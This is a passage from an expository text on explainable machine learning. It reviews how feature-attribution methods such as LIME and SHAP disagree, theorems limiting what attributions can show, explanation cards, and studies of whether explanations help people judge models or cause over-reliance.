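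The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires both to match. The other two measures compare the order of any features the user cares about. In the loan table, narrow LIME and SHAP with the average reference have the same top two features, with the same signs but in the opposite order, so their feature and sign agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

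They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods (plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). They used data from COMPAS risk scores (seven features), German credit records (20 features), news sentences and photographs. They took enough samples for each method's results to stabilize, and computed exact Shapley values for COMPAS, so LIME's sampling noise and SHAP's run-to-run variation explain little of what they found.

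- For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases, meaning that they tended to order the features in opposite ways.
- On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about large image segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which the researchers compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

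Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data than on COMPAS, perhaps because there were more features to rank. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from the first pair disagreed strongly with methods from the second. Only the second pair multiplies by the input, so the two pairs measure different things. Such differences probably account for much of the disagreement, as in the loan table, and don't mean that a method has failed.

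Disagreement between explanations still causes problems for users. In a second study, 25 people each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they had to choose between explanations, they often cited a method's theory or publication date (33%) or said that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Choosing by intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness to the model.

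Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of answers about everyday practice described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five didn't know what to do, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

Even methods that share Shapley's formula can disagree. In 2026, the corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues showed low agreement with ordinary SHAP scores.

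To sort out such conflicts, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing the methods' references and value functions and measuring the approximation error of each. A disagreement is real only if it remains after all of these checks, and no disagreement in the loan table does.

### One approximation for each neighbourhood

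*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including all six in the disagreement study, each find the linear model that best matches the black box on average over some set of points, called a neighbourhood. The neighbourhood differs between methods.

Plain gradients use a neighbourhood that shrinks to the input itself, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients uses the line between the input and zero. These three methods match the black box's gradients, while LIME and KernelSHAP match its outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off at random but weight the results differently. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, don't fit this scheme.

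The researchers then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple type can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. The theorem makes almost no assumptions about the black box, but it is informative only if d is above zero, that is, if no simple model matches the black box everywhere.

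For the loan formula and linear explanations, d is 0.075, because the interaction between income and savings makes every additive formula wrong by at least that much for someone. An explanation that is accurate close to the applicant can be much further off elsewhere. For example, LIME's coefficients approach 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 as its kernel narrows. These coefficients give the right score for the applicant and for anyone who differs from the applicant in only one feature. For someone with a low income, savings and a debt, they predict 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.4, but the true score is 0.1.

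The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it may be one that nobody cares about. Users can therefore still get a good explanation by deciding which cases matter and fitting the approximation to those. Han and colleagues add that developers should test the fit on altered inputs they didn't use for fitting, as they would with any other model. As far as the researchers know, LIME's software doesn't do this.

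They also propose a minimum standard called *model recovery*. If the black box is a simple model of the type used for explanations, a method should be able to return that model exactly. LIME would pass if the lender used the additive formula 0.125 + 0.45I + 0.25S − 0.2D, because LIME's coefficients would then be the same at every kernel width.

### Questions that attributions can't answer

Earlier examples showed how SHAP users can go wrong by reading a positive attribution as "more of this raises the score" or a zero as "this doesn't matter". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither reading is safe for any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is *linear*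 in the paper's sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose we explain its prediction at x = 1, using x = 0 as the reference.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
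| 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in all three rows. But a slight increase in x raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged, so nobody could predict the effect of the increase from the attribution alone.

In the general theorem, this is a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Someone who ignores the explanation and says "rises" with probability p is right about rising models with probability p and about falling ones with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum for every model in the class.

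The theorem's first main assumption is that the features are continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and that part of the reference population lies outside the range of values the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's output to vary freely between that range and the population outside it, as it can in ordinary neural networks. The loan model doesn't meet these conditions because its three features are yes/no. A class of linear models doesn't meet them either, and attributions do answer such questions for linear models.

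This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem doesn't show that this conclusion was false, but the values alone couldn't support it.

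Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties. The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a very small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question and then testing the model directly. Comparing the outputs at x = 1 and x = 1.1 shows whether that slight increase in x raises the output. Running an X-ray classifier on the same images with the watermark altered shows whether it relies on the watermark. Answering the refused applicant's question about clearing the debt takes a single run. This approach requires access to the model, and the number of runs grows quickly if the question covers many features or a wide range of values. It also gives the model's output only for the inputs tested.

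### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation lets a person conclude with certainty about the model's behaviour on other cases. They start with all the models the person considers possible. The prediction rules out some, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation *informative* if, for a random sample of other cases, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

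A lender can approve or refuse eight kinds of loan applicant in 2⁸ = 256 possible ways. Learning that it refused one applicant leaves 128 possibilities, and learning that it would have approved that applicant if the debt had been cleared leaves 64, so this counterfactual explanation is informative. With continuous features, however, a counterfactual gives the decision at one exact combination of values that no other applicant will share. It is informative about other applicants only if the model's output can't change too abruptly as the features change.

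The results therefore depend on which models are possible:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | One whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
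| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results share an idea. Given any model that fits the prediction and any finite sample of other cases, one can alter the model in tiny regions that miss the whole sample so that it produces the explanation the person received. The model's outputs on the sample don't change, so the explanation can't rule them out. For the same reason, adding more uninformative explanations, even a thousand, provides no further information.

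Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals guarantee the model's decision throughout a region. If the nearest approved application is a certain distance from a refused one, the model refuses every application closer than that. But most software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so it provides no such guarantee.

These theorems cover only conclusions that can be drawn with certainty. They count every function in the class as possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging, where an occasional false lead does little harm. An applicant who plans two years of saving around an explanation needs a more reliable one.

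A model can also be simple in this theory without being readable. The thirty-question tree discussed earlier has a billion end points, but its depth is limited, so SHAP values for it count as informative. The proof for that case relies on samples of more than a billion applicants. Being informative is a weak requirement, which the researchers call necessary but not sufficient.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof requires only model multiplicity. For example, two of the one-rule lists from earlier are equally accurate, but one uses savings and ignores debt, while the other does the opposite. Ranking either feature higher for both lists would be wrong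 for one of them. One way to avoid this is to report a tie. A lender that only has to explain its current model can instead give up stability across models.

All of this assumes that the supplier is honest. A developer can make a biased model produce harmless-looking explanations, so an auditor shouldn't accept such explanations as proof that a model is fair.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

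If an attribution's meaning depends on its settings, the least a researcher can do is report them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. Here it is filled in for the SHAP explanation with the average reference:

| Item | Entry for the loan explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The lender's formula; the score, not the decision |
| 2. Features and display | Three yes/no features; signed values |
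| 3. Reference | All eight kinds of applicant, equally weighted |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling of coalitions | All eight coalitions, no sampling |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Exact, no random seed |
| 8. Sanity check | Debt's value becomes 0 if its coefficient is set to 0 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.026 for single changes; identical on every run |
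| 10. Known failure modes | Hides the interaction between income and savings |

Items 3 and 4 would have prevented most of the confusion in the table at the start of this section. Item 8 simplifies the weight-randomization test. Item 9 is less helpful than it looks, because the infidelity score depends on which changes the researcher tries. The checklist is written for researchers and would be of little use to a rejected applicant.

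### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues designed explanation cards for the people who receive explanations. Each card contains the explanation and a plain-language description of which conclusions the reader can draw from it. The provider has to do the extra analysis this requires.

Their example for loans is the German credit tree from the section on counterfactuals. The full card has four parts:

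1. *The explanation.* The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks.
2. *Where the advice holds.* It remains valid if the applicant saves more than that, provided that they don't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
3. *A warning.* Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
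4. *Who else it applies to.* Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and the same advice.

The second part comes from the tree. Every approved application reaches an end point of the tree, and the answers along the way define a range for each feature. Anyone within those ranges is approved. For the fourth part, the provider finds the cases that were also refused and that the suggested change would bring within the approved ranges.

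The same steps work for the small loan tree, which tests income, then savings if income is high, then debt if there are no savings. If the refused applicant gains savings, they reach the end point "high income, savings". Debt isn't on that path, so the card could give a more useful explanation than the bare counterfactual: "You will be approved if you gain savings, whether or not you still have the debt, as long as your income stays high."

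Clearing the debt leads to a different end point, "high income, no savings, no debt". A card built the same way would guarantee approval only while the applicant has no savings, even though gaining savings as well would raise the score to 0.9. The method guarantees approval within one end point and doesn't check whether neighbouring end points also lead to approval. The condition about checking accounts in the German example may be stricter than necessary for the same reason.

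Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region around it is informative, however small the region. The card therefore has to give the region's size, because a guarantee that covers only a few marks and a few days of the applicant's age would be useless even though it satisfies the theorem.

They also made a card for doctors who use SHAP to understand predictions of heart disease. In one of their plots, SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to the one in question, but the predicted risk fell when they increased only that patient's age. The card therefore adds upper and lower limits for how much the prediction changes when age alone changes, based on the 50 most similar patients. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of age. A similar card for the loan model would show that savings add anything from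 0.1 to 0.4, an interaction that the SHAP values don't show.

Cards are easiest to produce for a single decision tree, because the ranges can be read directly from it, but the lender could publish a small enough tree instead. Finding a region in which the decision never changes is much harder for a random forest or a neural network. The guarantee also no longer holds if the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns.

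## What explanations do for the people who use them

Even an accurate explanation may not help anyone. Researchers test this by giving people a task, such as judging a classifier or deciding a case, and comparing how well they do it with and without explanations.

### Spotting a bad classifier

The researchers who developed LIME ran several such experiments in 2016. In one, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, in which every wolf and none of the huskies had snow in the background. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background.

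Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not for most of it.

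Another experiment compared two classifiers, one trained on the original newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism and the other on a cleaned version without many of the misleading words. The original classifier got 94.0% of the held-out posts right and the cleaned one 88.6%, but on newly collected web pages about the two subjects, the original got 57.3% right and the cleaned one 69.0%. Lay people from an online work platform saw six-word explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six documents. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier as the one that would do better in the real world, whereas choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the original. They also did well with explanations from the simpler word-deletion method, though LIME's worked better.

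In another experiment, lay people improved the worse classifier by marking which words in the explanations to delete. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total.

These results show that explanations can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. But the researchers had planted the snow and already knew about the newsgroup words. Both faults are also easy to recognise, since snow, for example, clearly isn't part of a wolf. A fault that resembles a sensible reason would be harder to notice, and the explanation might not reveal it, as sometimes happened with the identification codes on scanned pages.

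### Accuracy on individual decisions

The people in the LIME experiments judged a classifier as a whole. A doctor or loan officer more often has to decide whether one prediction is right. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments on such decisions, in which people classified cases. Each effect in the table is a difference in average accuracy divided by how much accuracy varies between people.

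| Prediction with explanation, compared with | People | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The AI's prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment described below, these effects amount to about six points and one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. In an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found only a small additional effect of explanations, which was not statistically significant.

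Even the one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, which arises, for example, when researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or when they report results selectively. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in experiments with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four experiments had a high risk, but leaving them out reduces the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. The benefit over no help did not grow with the risk of bias in this way.

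The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still do moderate good or harm.

Explanations can help with some tasks even when their average benefit across tasks is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation made people better at detecting deceptive texts. In the other, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have.

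A loan officer who reviews the refused application may be in the same position. The officer can already see the high income, the lack of savings and the debt, and the SHAP values for these features add no information about whether the applicant will repay. An explanation that includes the debt would mainly help if the officer knew the record of it was wrong.

### Over-reliance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A rise in accuracy can conceal over-reliance, because people who follow a mostly correct system more often will be right more often, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes.

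This seems to have happened when Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but people showed no sign of getting better at catching errors.

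Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the car's specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People evidently took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

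Over all cases, showing the two assessments made people accept correct advice more often, by 4.9 percentage points, and reject wrong advice less often, by 6.1 points. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, showing the assessments would make them less accurate overall when the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

Someone who always followed the AI would have been right in 75% of cases, but even the best group averaged 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An organisation that only wants accuracy on cases like these could tell its staff to follow the AI. But the explanations in this experiment gave people no measurable help in catching the AI's mistakes, which matters if an organisation employs staff to do that.

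*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested explanations in a setting closer to real work. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real card payments. They saw the model's risk score and, in most cases, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing features.

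None of the eight explanations reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Three of them clearly made people more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58% compared with no explanation. The researchers see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Their evidence is indirect, since people can feel surer of a decision without having deferred to the machine.

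Standard metrics did not predict which explanations people found clear. The version with the best deletion score and the version with the best insertion score were the two that people rated least clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand.

Most remedies for over-reliance either prompt people to consider the evidence themselves or are meant to improve their understanding of the system, often through explanations. The results above give more reason to try the first approach. Mishra and colleagues report that "cognitive forcing", which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Giving people something they can check may also help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which a language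 model's explanations could increase reliance on its answers, while links to sources helped people reject the wrong ones.

### Experiments with readable models

A readable model might avoid these problems because nobody has to trust a separate explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. For nearly all the apartments, every group saw the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

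People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, which makes it the most simulatable of the four models in Lipton's sense. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though the model's estimates were better than their own.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

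Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants first made their own estimates without the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Both results fit the suspicion and suggest easy ways to reduce the problem.

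The experiments don't undermine Rudin's main reasons for preferring readable models. The participants were lay people pricing one apartment at a time, while the doctors who recognised the asthma pattern were experts examining what a model had learned. But a lender shouldn't assume that showing loan officers the formula will make them better at noticing unusual applicants.

### Accuracy of the explanation and understanding of the model

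Researchers who measure faithfulness usually assume that people learn more from a more accurate explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), with 200 people and a simulated AI. The AI sorted wavy line graphs into two classes according to whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight was supposed to mark that stretch, but the researchers varied its overlap with the true location between groups, at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones. They also described the rule they thought it used.

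| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two groups with the least accurate highlights had learned almost nothing. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. A large improvement in a faithfulness score can therefore make a difference to users, but a small one may not.

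The highlights showed people where to look but not what to look for. Even when the highlights were perfect, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many others did little better than chance. Of the 23 who reached that score, 11 failed to describe the rule correctly.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlights. Baer and colleagues found that people who rated their understanding higher made better predictions only when the highlights were fully accurate. They tested one simple rule and one kind of error, so inaccuracy probably starts to matter at a different point for other explanations.

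An explanation's form may matter as well as its accuracy. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI's prediction. One group got no explanation, a second got feature importance scores, a third got counterfactuals with exact values, and a fourth got counterfactuals with a range for each feature. An explanation card similarly gives the range in which advice holds.

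Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those without an explanation. They were also more likely to let the AI set the price for them. This probably helped, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

People given ranges did better than people given no explanation, but not significantly better than those given other explanations, so Röber and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that ranges are clearly superior. No group was better than the others at predicting the AI's output for new houses, so any advantage seems to have come from using the prediction well rather than from understanding the model. The participants also were not trying to change a decision, as the refused loan applicant would be.

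### What practitioners report

Data scientists have more training than most of these participants, but they misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how they use the SHAP software and a package for building additive models. The researchers interviewed six data scientists, watched 11 use the tools and surveyed 197. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the study found that data scientists tend to misuse explanations from tools like SHAP and rely on them too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that people take SHAP's charts at face value, and that someone who has spent a long time building a model may be quicker to accept an explanation that fits their existing beliefs.

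More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Many questions allowed more than one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
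| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Said explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |
| Said explanations helped moderately | 32.4% |

About three quarters (26 people) said that explanations had helped at least moderately, and 15 said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven people gave both answers. The researchers caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

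Published research gives practitioners little guidance here. The same researchers analyzed 617 conference papers and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness but only 11% included a study with users.

### Debugging and decision support

The practitioners' enthusiasm may be consistent with Haag's small effects, because they mostly concern different uses. In the survey, 58.8% of respondents wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Haag's figures are for people classifying individual cases.

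A misleading explanation usually does less harm in debugging than in a decision about a single case. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can edit the snow out of some photographs and rerun the classifier. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer has lost a little time, and if it's right, fixing the fault can improve many later predictions. A loan officer with one application and one explanation usually has no comparable way to test whether the prediction is right, and even a good explanation can improve only that one decision.

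However, the evidence that explanations help with debugging is weaker than this argument suggests. LIME's experiments used faults that the researchers already knew about, and the survey recorded opinions. Those opinions deserve some weight, since a developer who has found and fixed a real bug has good grounds for calling an explanation useful. But the survey did not show how many had done so, and the fraud reviewers became more confident without becoming measurably more accurate. A stronger test would give developers models with undisclosed faults and count the real faults and false alarms they reported, with and without explanations.

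Researchers have run many controlled experiments on explanations for decision support, and the better ones give little reason to expect that explanations improve decisions. A lender whose staff already see the model's scores could still add explanations for other reasons, such as the duty to tell applicants why it refused them. It should then check separately how often staff accept the model's correct advice and how often they catch its mistakes, because overall accuracy could rise even if staff caught fewer mistakes.
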